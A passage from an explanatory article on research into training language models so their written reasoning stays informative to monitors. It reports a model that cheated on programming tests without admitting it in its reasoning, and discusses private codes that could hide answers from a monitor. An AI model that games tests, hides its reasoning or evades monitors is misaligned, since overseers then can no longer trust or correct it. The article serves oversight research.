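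For longer answers, they divide the result by the answer's length. Suppose a model attempts a question four times and answers B in the first attempt. B has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning from the first attempt and one other, and 0.1 after the reasoning from the remaining two. The average is 0.5, so the reward for the first attempt is log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If all four pieces of reasoning were so vague that B had a probability of 0.5 after each, the reward would be log(1), or zero.

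A model could in principle earn this reward by developing a private code in which harmless-looking phrases stand for particular answers. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalised changes in how the model got from a given piece of reasoning to an answer. No monitor took part in the training, so the model had no particular monitor to evade.

They tested the method on models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. One small model had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in its reasoning. After the new training, its cheating fell from 86.3 to 26.6 per cent of attempts, and correct programs rose from 11.2 to 48.6 per cent. A monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4 per cent. Rewarding the model just for writing more made its reasoning about as long as the new training did, but raised the share of cheating caught to only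 3.9 per cent.

The improvement might have come from better reasoning or from better programming after the same reasoning. To find out which, Anwar and colleagues combined the reasoning of one version of the model with the programming of the other. Most of the gain came from the new reasoning, since the old version wrote correct programs when given the new version's reasoning. This is good evidence that training changed reasoning that affected the answer, and didn't just make the text more presentable.

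Results on other tasks are more mixed. In tests with harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting whether the model's answer would be safe, but the reasoning did not have a measurably stronger effect on the answer. On Scruples, the moral-judgment test on which OpenAI had found very low monitorability, the share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24 to 32 per cent when the prompt pushed the model toward one answer. The confidence intervals (16 to 33 and 23 to 41) overlap so much that the rise could be due to chance.

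To show that grading had improved a model's reasoning, researchers would need to compare it with a copy trained only on answers. They should judge cheating from the results, for instance with tests the model has never seen, because a grader may have changed what the reasoning admits. The two possibilities lead to different expectations:

| Comparison with the copy trained only on answers | If grading improved the reasoning | If grading improved only the text |
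|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new problems that require written reasoning | Higher | About the same |
| Answers of an untrained model that receives the reasoning | Better | No better |
| Effect of replacing the reasoning with another attempt's | The answer changes more often | The answer changes no more often |
| Cheating | Less common, or easier for a monitor to detect | As common, and harder for a monitor to detect |

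Anwar and colleagues' programming experiment meets several of these expectations, but they started with a model they had deliberately spoiled, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. They also say nobody yet knows whether the gains would last through further training, or hold in models that can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.
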